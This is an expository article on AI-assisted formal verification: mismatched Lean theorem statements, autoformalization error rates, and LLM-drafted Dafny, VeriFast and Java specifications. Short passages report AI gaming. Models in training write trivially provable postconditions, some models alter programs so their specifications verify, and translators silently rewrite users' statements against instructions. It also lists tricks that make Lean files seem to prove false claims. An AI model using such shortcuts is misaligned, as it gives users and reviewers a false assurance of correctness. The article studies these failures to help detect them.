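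The theorem proved in Lean is sometimes not the one in the paper's title. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. One of them proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Buzzard reports that its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which he still considers an impressive achievement. He counts about 38 papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

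In the earlier formula, *v* depends mainly on the length of the statement plus any definitions that experts haven't already checked. A shared library reduces *v* because experts can review a definition once and then use it in thousands of theorems. A public leaderboard run by Lean takes advantage of this by mostly accepting problems stated with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. People review each problem once, and comparator then checks every submitted solution.

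But expert time also limits how fast the library can grow. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. The Next Web reports a backlog of around 3,000 proposed changes. New definitions therefore often end up in libraries that no expert has reviewed, such as the AI-written one that Axiom used, so each reader has to check those definitions separately.

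### Files that build without proving what they seem to

A Lean file can build successfully without proving what it appears to prove. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates this with very small files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The table shows what catches each trick.

| Trick | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Leaving the proof unfinished with the placeholder `sorry` | a build warning, and `#print axioms` |
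| Adding "2 + 2 = 5" as a new axiom | `#print axioms` |
| Switching off the kernel's check | rerunning the proof with leanchecker or nanoda |
| Using a number system with only one number | reading the statement |
| Redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1 | reading the definitions |
| Defining "prime" so that 1 counts as prime | reading the definition |

Software catches the first three tricks. The placeholder shows up as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so a search for unexpected axioms finds it. Switching off the kernel's check does not show up in the list of axioms, which is why rerunning the check independently matters.

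The proofs in the other three files are valid. In a system with only one number, all numbers are equal, so 2 + 2 does equal 5. Comparator can catch a redefined plus sign if it has a trusted reference file, because the two statements then use different definitions. It can't catch an error in the reference file itself, so someone has to read that file first.

Bugs in Lean itself are a further risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short file that appeared to prove the theorem by exploiting one. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function and its compiled version gave different answers for the same input. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used the `native_decide` feature, which accepts the result of running compiled code, and `#print axioms` listed the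 extra assumption. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

A bug in the kernel would be more serious, because the list of axioms might look normal. Buzzard notes that Lean has had one such bug and could have others. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, since both would need to make the same mistake. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds a flaw, either a subtle error in the statement or a bug in Lean.

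### What a checked proof leaves out

A checked proof establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but it doesn't explain why the statement is true or whether it matters. The Fermat proof is particularly hard to learn from. Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude described the proof as "not readable as mathematics" and found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. Buzzard's project still has to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will do this.

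The proof also needs upkeep. When Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and the matching version of Mathlib, about a fifth of the proof files needed individual repairs. Agents can make these repairs, and the statement a person has to read stays the same.

Formal proofs may also change when mathematicians publish. Fortnow observes that people now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing an explanation others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related fluid equations, held back one result because its Lean verification hadn't finished.

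Even when a written explanation exists, the formal proof may not support it. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. Such a mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, since the kernel checked a complete proof of the formal statement. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof, or reuse one of its steps, still has to check it by hand.

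## Errors in translating mathematical statements into formal logic

Someone has to write a mathematical statement in a formal language, such as Lean, before a computer can check a proof of it. Most mathematicians don't write Lean, so they need a translator, and increasingly they use a language model. Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. It saves experts from writing the specification themselves, but it saves reviewing time only if people can trust the result without reading it closely.

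The model receives a theorem in English and returns a Lean statement, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof will go. The statement is faithful if it means the same as the English. Compiling the statement doesn't test faithfulness, because Lean never receives the English. A misformalization is a statement that compiles but isn't faithful.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

By the extreme value theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set on the real line is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints; the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive are an example. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give three Lean versions of the theorem, all of which compile. In each, *K* is a compact set and *f* is a continuous function on it.

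| Version | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If *K* is nonempty, some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | true |
| "Nonempty" missing | Some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | false, because an empty *K* contains no *x* |
| Quantifiers swapped | If *K* is nonempty, then for every *y* in *K* some *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | trivially true: choose *x* = *y* |

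As with the faulty versions of Fermat's Last Theorem, attempting a proof would probably reveal the error in the second version but not in the third. The third means only that each value of *f* is at most some value of *f*, which is true of any function on any set.

The English sentence doesn't contain "nonempty" either. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version. A faithful translator has to add only the conditions the author meant but didn't state.

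In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. They describe the system as state of the art, but translation has improved so quickly that this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### How many compiling statements are wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *Beyond Compilation*, using 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean, and a theorem can have several correct Lean versions, so there were no reference translations to check against. Instead, they accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

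They tested eight systems. Seven had a single attempt at each statement. These were two general-purpose models, three specialised translators and two models built for proving theorems. The eighth, an agent based on GPT-5.2, could look up definitions, get a draft from a specialised translator, compile its work and read the error messages.

To check the model judges, three people graded 59 translations by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, without seeing the judges' grades. The automatic rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the 59. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

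The table shows the main results, along with those of two newer models that Zhang and colleagues added later.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Real errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

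The three specialised translators had only 10% to 14% of their statements accepted, and the two provers had about 5% to 6%, so models trained to prove given theorems are evidently poor at writing theorem statements.

The agent's results show the risk of relying on compilation, since more than a quarter of its compiling statements were wrong. The share of its statements that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that were accepted. Human reviewers confirmed translation errors in statements making up 23.8 of those points and judged the other 5.7 points (13 statements) faithful.

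Some errors are hard to see. One theorem says that an analytic function *g* has a logarithm exactly when *g* is never zero and *g* turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that, for each loop, *some* shrinkable loop exists. A loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so the condition rules nothing out.

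Another error came from a convention in Mathlib. The source statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, on the assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the Lean conditions without containing the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The convention doesn't appear in the code, so only someone who already knew it could spot the problem.

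The human labels are also imperfect. On the rejected statements, any two reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three wrong translations, including one that left out the condition *a* ≤ *b*.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the translator

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their statements accepted in one attempt, without tools, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same rule. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these runs because Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable. Only 4 of the two models' 54 rejected statements appear to contain translation errors, so the rejection rate of about one in six probably overstates how often they mistranslate.

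That count comes from a second round of AI review, in which Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, classified each rejection and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. Zhang and colleagues first tried this procedure on rejections that people had already labelled. It found 47 of the 57 errors, missing about one in six. If it is equally sensitive with the newer models, the 54 rejections contain at most about five errors. One weakness is that Claude reviewed some of its own translations.

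GPT-5.2 often rejected correct statements because they used an unusual but equivalent form. It was also inconsistent. In one case, the two models wrote identical text, and GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2. In nine cases, it accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent.

A short calculation shows why this matters more as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of compiling statements that are wrong, *f* the share of right statements that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong statements that it accepts. Wrong statements that the judge rejects make up *e*(1 − *m*) of the total, and right statements that it rejects make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

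*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of a system's statements are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If 1% are wrong, only 8% of the rejections are real errors, because nearly all the statements it checks are correct. The measured error rate can't fall much below the judge's false-rejection rate, however good the translator becomes.

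This limits how much time a model judge can save an expert. An expert who read only the 54 rejected statements would find about four errors. Requiring a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, to reject a statement as well would keep all four errors and cut the false alarms from 49 to 29. The expert would still miss any errors among the accepted statements. Nobody reviewed those for these two models, so the models' overall error rate is unknown, though probably much lower than the agent's. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training, and none of the statements comes from current research.

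### Errors in research problems and their sources

Zhang and colleagues found that 18 of their 227 textbook statements were defective before anyone translated them. Nine were false as written, seven had lost necessary context when extracted from the book, and two used an undefined term. One of the false statements, about products of compact spaces, fails if one of the spaces is empty. Claude added the missing condition, while GPT-6 Astra translated the statement literally. GPT-5.2 rejected Claude's repair and scored the literal version 10, but did the opposite on another false statement. It isn't obvious which response is better, because an expert who wants a usable theorem needs the repair, while one who is checking the textbook needs the literal version.

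The best record of such problems in research mathematics is *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind. The collection includes 1,642 open problems, many of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper divides into six types:

| Origin | Type | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
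| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changes what a formula compares |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | The formalizer overlooks how Lean represents an object |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | A condition in the source is missing |
| Underspecified source | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all sufficiently large *N*" but doesn't say so |
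| Wrong source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | One paper drops the words "at most" from an earlier paper's condition |
| Wrong source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The original problem omits a necessary bound |

A typical semantic error occurred in a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and the coefficients above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition's requirement that every coefficient be odd. The corrected version applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the highest power.

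About 87% of the fixed errors were made in translating sources that were clear and correct. A Lean expert can usually repair these by comparing the code with the text. The other 39 came from the source, and fixing them may require someone who knows the field well enough to tell what the author meant. In such cases, formalization can improve the mathematics itself. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question needed several more conditions, and its wording has since changed.

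These counts cover only errors that somebody found, so they don't give an error rate. For that, *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from a fixed test set, which found 14 unfaithful ones and may have missed others. Seven of the 14 were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the source intended. Only those three could give a solver undeserved credit. The audit found these errors even though the collection requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to check every contribution.

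OpenAI took the statement for its Navier–Stokes proof from the collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The statement had therefore been through the collection's review process, and OpenAI had not written it to suit its own argument. The audit suggests that this is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the statement was translated correctly.

### Open problems proved "as stated"

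An error in a formal statement can turn a hard open problem into an easy one. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the AI system Aristotle a formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, and it produced a proof in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who cared about Erdős problems first needed to confirm that the formal statement was right.

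Aristotle's proof was valid, but the statement it proved wasn't the problem Erdős had intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem. An earlier paper had posed a harder version, which remained open at the time.

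*Formal Conjectures* reports a separate mistake in the Lean statement, an unintended extra condition that could have made the result weaker than the published problem. Aristotle's proof happened not to use that condition.

Erdős Problem 728 shows how easily a missing bound can make a problem trivial. Roughly, it asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that:

- *a* and *b* are each greater than *εn*, for a small positive number *ε*;
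- *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*;
- *a* + *b* is greater than *n* + *C* log *n*, for a given constant *C*.

Setting *a* = *b* = *n* for a large enough *n* solves the problem as written. Both sides of the division are then *n*!·*n*!, and 2*n* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n*. The intended problem also requires *a* + *b* to be less than *n* plus a larger multiple of log *n*, which rules out this trivial answer for large *n*. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) explains in ordinary mathematics how GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved a version with both bounds, and describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

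Erdős problems may be unusually prone to this. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website about them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Many of the problems have also received little attention, so mistakes could survive for decades. But an expert writing down a new requirement is in a similar position, because nobody else has tested the wording yet.

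*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers, cites a Google DeepMind study in which graders judged only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* argues that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between candidate solutions and meaningfully correct ones. Such a proof rules out solutions whose arguments are wrong, but not correct solutions to the wrong question.

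### How compiler feedback can hide a mistake

When a translation fails to compile, the usual remedy is to give the model Lean's error message and let it try again. The model can then fix its Lean code without changing the meaning, or it can remove the error by changing what the statement says, and Lean accepts either version.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by switching their agent's tools on and off. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of statements that took one or two steps and only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. An expert with limited time could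 therefore start by checking the translations that took the most steps to compile.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, saw the same effect in a classroom. LeanSide lets students who don't know Lean write proofs in ordinary language. It turns each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove it, and translates the result back into English. In 23 study sessions, experts judged whether each Lean statement matched what the student had written:

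| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The translations were about eleven times as likely to be unfaithful when the student was wrong as when the student was right. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched. Lean can't compile a product of such matrices, so the translation module kept revising its statement until it compiled. This meant correcting the student's mistake, even though the module was instructed to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

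This unreliability is especially serious in a tool meant to find mistakes. Similarly, if an expert makes a mistake in a specification and asks a model to formalize it, the expert may never learn of the mistake, or the model may repair it in a way the expert didn't intend.

Silent correction can also be useful. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the authors used Aristotle to formalize a proof that ChatGPT had drafted. They later noticed that a function in the draft lacked a property the proof needed, which puzzled them because the Lean proof was already complete. When they translated the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The published proof uses Aristotle's version, but the replacement meant that the Lean proof had not verified ChatGPT's draft.

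Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this tendency. They changed a single number, symbol or step in a theorem or its written proof, often introducing an error, and had seven systems translate the result. A faithful translation would keep the change. When the change was to a number in the proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in about 94% to 96% of the outputs that clearly showed either the original or the changed number. In one problem, they altered the proof to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge, a specialised translator, wrote 2².

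The systems followed changes to the theorem statement more often, but Gemini still restored the original in 73% to 86% of clear cases. These were well-known competition and textbook-style problems, so Gemini may have been recalling the familiar version. If so, the risk is greatest when an expert's statement deliberately differs slightly from a standard result.

### Sensitivity to wording

A reliable translator should also give equivalent results when someone rewords a theorem without changing its meaning. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) tested this with 60 fixed rewording rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They report that, across seven models, the two wordings gave provably equivalent Lean statements in only 19% to 56% of cases.

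Most of the failures were statements that didn't compile, not compiled statements that differed in meaning. On undergraduate theorems, the four general-purpose models often used names that don't exist in Mathlib, such as `SimpleGroup` instead of `IsSimpleGroup`. When both versions compiled, they were usually almost identical. The exact consistency rates deserve some caution because Feng and colleagues say they counted any pair with a non-compiling statement as inconsistent, yet both statements compiled in only about 7% to 21% of the general-purpose models' pairs, too few to produce the reported rates. The low compilation rates also make the study look dated. In its tests, GPT-5.4 compiled about 12% of the undergraduate statements and 16% of the competition problems, whereas GPT-6 Astra compiled 94% of Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements.

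Gui and colleagues found that wording also affected the translation of whole proofs. They had language models rewrite each theorem and its proof in four ways, then counted the translations that compiled and that a model judged faithful. On competition problems, one system's score rose from 1.2% with the original wording to 12.7% with one of the rewrites, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6% with two of them. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but lower on all four rewrites, so a ranking based on a single wording can be misleading.

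A translation that fails to compile is mostly an inconvenience for an expert, because the failure is visible and the model can try again. The serious errors are in translations that compile, and these now seem rare enough in textbook mathematics that a reader could go through dozens of correct statements before finding one.

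## Language models that draft program specifications

Requirements for programs tend to be rougher than textbook theorems, which many people have usually read before anyone translates them into Lean. A requirement may exist only as a sentence in a comment, or only in the code itself, so a language model has to guess more when turning it into a formal specification. The model also has to write more, because a program verifier needs several kinds of annotation, only some of which an expert has to review.

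### How a verifier checks a short program

The Dafny program below adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It closely follows an example from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026).

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
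    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the `ensures` line is the postcondition, and the two `invariant` lines are loop invariants. Dafny turns these annotations into logical claims, called proof obligations, for its automatic solver to prove. Here there are four:

1. The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point *k* and *total* are both 0. The first invariant becomes 0 ≤ *n*, which the precondition guarantees, and the second becomes 0 = 0.
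2. Each pass preserves the invariants. The loop runs only if *k* < *n*, so adding 1 to *k* can't take it past *n*. The new total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1), which equals (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2. That is the second invariant with *k* + 1 in place of *k*.
3. The postcondition holds at the end. The loop stops when *k* is no longer less than *n*. The first invariant says that *k* is at most *n*, so *k* equals *n*, and the second invariant becomes the postcondition.
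4. The loop does stop, because *n* − *k* falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below 0.

Together these cover every permitted *n*. The precondition is necessary because if *n* were −3, the loop would never run and the program would return 0, but the formula gives 3.

### Wrong invariants fail, but wrong postconditions can pass

Suppose a model drafts the second invariant as `total == k * (k - 1) / 2`. This holds at the start, but after one pass the total is 1 and the formula gives 0, so the second obligation fails. An invariant that is true but too weak also causes a failure. Without `k <= n`, for example, the solver can't prove in the third step that *k* equals *n*. In either case Dafny reports the problem and the model tries again.

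Suppose the model drafts the postcondition as `total >= n`. The sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is never less than *n*, so Dafny can prove this, but a program that just returns *n* would also satisfy it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that models in training find such shortcuts. A precondition can also be wrong without causing verification to fail. With `requires n == 0`, for example, the guarantee covers only one input.

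An expert therefore has to read the preconditions, the postconditions and any definitions they use, but doesn't need to review invariants or assertions (intermediate facts that help the solver). Statements such as `assume`, which tell Dafny to accept a claim without proof, do need checking, but software can search for them. Breen and colleagues reject any program that contains one and use a second language model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term so that a condition is always true.

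Reading only a function's specification, rather than its code and proof annotations, can cut the reading considerably. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a linked list. Verifying it takes 34 lines of supporting annotations. The precondition and postcondition take one line each and rely on two short definitions. Together they require that the function receive a list that doesn't loop back on itself and return another such list. Even these few lines need careful reading, because a function that added nothing and returned the original list would also satisfy them.

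### Scoring a draft with altered results

Since a proof can't show that a postcondition is too weak, researchers test the specification itself. They run the program on some inputs and record the results. A good specification should accept these results and reject altered versions of them, known as mutants. The share of real results it accepts measures its correctness, and the share of mutants it rejects measures its completeness.

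Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, illustrate this with a function that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Consider three drafts of its specification:

- Draft A says that if the array isn't empty, the result is at least as large as every number in it.
- Draft B adds that the result is one of the numbers in the array.
- Draft C also adds that the result for an empty array is −1.

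| Input | Real result | Altered result | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The verifier can prove all three drafts, so only the completeness score distinguishes them. That score depends on which alterations the tester thought of, so a draft that rejects every one may still have gaps.

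A more basic limit is that the "real" results come from the program, so if the program has a bug, a specification with a perfect score describes the bug. Huang and colleagues therefore define completeness relative to the code, not to what its author intended. An expert who receives a draft with a perfect score still has to decide whether the program *should* do what the draft describes.

### How much verified drafts leave out

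In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) measured how often a specification is weak even though a verifier has accepted it. They collected 14,936 accepted specifications of Java methods, nearly all written by six language models and the rest by two older tools. About 23% had no postcondition, and in another 6% or so the model had changed the program. They then tested each specification on five real results and up to five altered versions of each. Only 36% accepted at least three quarters of the real results and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

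Houdini, one of the older tools, shows how misleading verification rates can be. It produced verified specifications for 94% of the methods in one benchmark, more than any language model, but adequate ones for only 2%. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so any postcondition would have passed verification.

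For this reason Misu and colleagues score preconditions separately, checking that they admit valid inputs and exclude those on which the method fails. In one example, a method switches the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's precondition excluded "+", which the method handles correctly. The model's postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". A single overall score wouldn't have shown that the precondition needed to be looser and the postcondition stricter.

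Two doctoral students with seven years of Java experience each rated 100 of the verified specifications without seeing the scores. The automatic verdict on adequacy, which uses only the two postcondition scores, matched their agreed judgment on 67. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs. The automatic verdict therefore can't replace an expert's review, but it can be used to send many weak drafts back before an expert sees them.

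The scores also help models write better drafts. Misu and colleagues showed coding agents the scores as they worked, then judged the final drafts on results the agents hadn't seen. With this feedback, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate specifications for 75% of the methods in one benchmark, up from 60%, and 41% in a second, up from 25%. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved by less, and fewer of its specifications verified, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove. Even with a recent model and good feedback, a quarter or more of the drafts were inadequate, though the methods were mostly short and the model could read their code.

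### Training models to write stronger specifications

Huang and colleagues used the completeness score to train models. Half of the reward is for a specification that compiles and verifies, and the other half depends on the share of altered results the specification rejects. A model gets no reward if it adds an `assume` statement, changes the program or writes a condition that is always true.

They tested the models on 232 programs translated from programming contests, with eight attempts at each. For their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the share of programs with a verified specification rose from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the share of altered results rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. These figures are low, but the model is small by current standards. GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model, rejected about the same share of altered results and had verified specifications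 for 22.8% of the programs.

Both halves of the reward were necessary. When the team trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected more altered results, but fewer of them verified than before training. A specification that rejects everything would get a perfect completeness score, so the score means little unless the specification is also true of the program.

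The experiment also exposed a problem with using existing specifications as a standard. One function searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The dataset's reference specification required the item to be in the list if the answer was true. It placed no condition on a false answer, so a function that always returned false would satisfy it. This specification rejected only two of eight altered results. A model rewarded for proving its specification at least as strong as the reference wrote one that rejected five, and it could earn no more reward by strengthening it. The model rewarded for completeness wrote a specification that rejected all eight.

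### Drafts that nobody has to read

Some drafted specifications need little review because they only help prove a property that a person has already stated. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's specification to check the call, so proving one property of a large program can require many specifications of its parts. These work like lemmas in a mathematical proof, so the final proof fails if one is false or too weak.

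*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts such specifications for C programs. The system alters the program itself instead of its results, for example by changing an operator, and discards alterations that compile to identical code. If the specification still holds for an altered program, it does not cover whatever changed. The system then shows the model one such program and prompts it for a condition that distinguishes that program from the original. It repeats this until the verifier rejects at least three quarters of the altered programs or five rounds have passed.

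The drafts were strong enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, compared with 883 for Codex running GPT-5. On the three projects where doctoral students had written the targets from the documentation and tests, the system proved 560 of 608, or 92%. An expert checking those projects would have to read the targets and the preconditions of any function that outside code can call, but not the specifications in between.

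Ma and colleagues also compared drafts with reference specifications for 50 files averaging 456 lines of code. Doctoral students wrote the references for most files, and the rest came from earlier work. About 97% of the drafted conditions were correct, and together they covered 76% of the reference conditions. Without the step that uses altered programs, coverage fell to 63%. The full process took about two hours of computing per file, whereas manually verifying one program in the study had taken five months.

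### Drafting from a description in words

The drafts discussed so far described existing code, but an expert who wants to check future programs has to start from a description of what those programs should do. Fan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 303 C functions, using VeriFast, a verifier that specialises in how programs use memory. They gave three models each function's code, with its intended behaviour stated either in English or in one of two formal versions.

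VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs, mostly because the models made mistakes with its specialised rules. The newest of the three models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models would probably do much better, but starting from English descriptions may still weaken their specifications. The final preconditions and postconditions were equivalent or stronger in 97% of cases when the models started from formal conditions, compared with 83% when they started from English, where 13% were weaker than intended.

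Some of that gap may be a matter of opinion. The reviewers who compared the conditions initially disagreed on more than 275 of the 909 outputs that came from English descriptions, because the English was ambiguous, a problem that a better model would not resolve. Their overall agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny specifications. A language model compared each specification with the original problem and flagged 14 (5.6%) as needing changes in meaning, and the team revised all 14. People reviewed only the flagged specifications, so the true error rate may be higher if the model missed some errors.

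The contest's own tests offer a second check on these specifications. The team's system wrote programs and proved them correct for 56% of the problems, compared with 12% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The team then ran the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems on the contest's tests; 38 passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. This is good evidence that the specifications described the right results, though a program that runs out of time may never produce an answer to check. Most of the specifications set no limit on speed, so the system could choose slow programs that were easier to verify. Dafny's translation of the programs into Python also slowed them down.

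### Errors in half of a benchmark's specifications

People also make mistakes when they write specifications. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A model first writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed both stages for only one task.

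*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the CLEVER benchmark with three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. If an agent concluded that two specifications weren't equivalent, it had to argue either that one was wrong or that both were reasonable readings of the description. The researchers inspected the Claude agent's findings and sent them to CLEVER's creators, who reviewed every one and agreed that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. One more task had a faulty helper function. The other two agents' findings weren't used in that review, but at least one of the two had also blamed the benchmark in 77 of the 81 cases.

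The table groups the errors in the 80 specifications. Five of the specifications contain two types, so the counts add up to 85.

| Error | Specifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong requirement | 21 | The specification of an encryption function describes decryption |
| Writes "and" where it should say "if … then" | 15 | It demands that a divisor be positive instead of assuming so, and no program can satisfy it when the divisor is 0 |
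| Leaves out brackets | 12 | A formula for an area places no limit on the answer unless one length is 0 |
| Omits a condition or special case | 12 | A program that drops repeated items passes |
| Overlooks how Lean treats numbers or missing items | 11 | Subtraction stops at zero, so a negative answer becomes 0 |
| Covers inputs it shouldn't | 7 | It compares a path with others of the wrong length, so none can qualify as the smallest |
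| Includes a clause that is too easy to satisfy | 5 | "Or" in place of "and" cancels the requirement to return the longest item |
| Is too strict | 2 | The permitted error is too small for an answer rounded to two decimal places |

Errors in using Lean affected 48 of the 80 specifications. Someone who knows Lean well could find many of these without knowing much about the task, but to find the wrong requirements, the reader has to compare them with the description.

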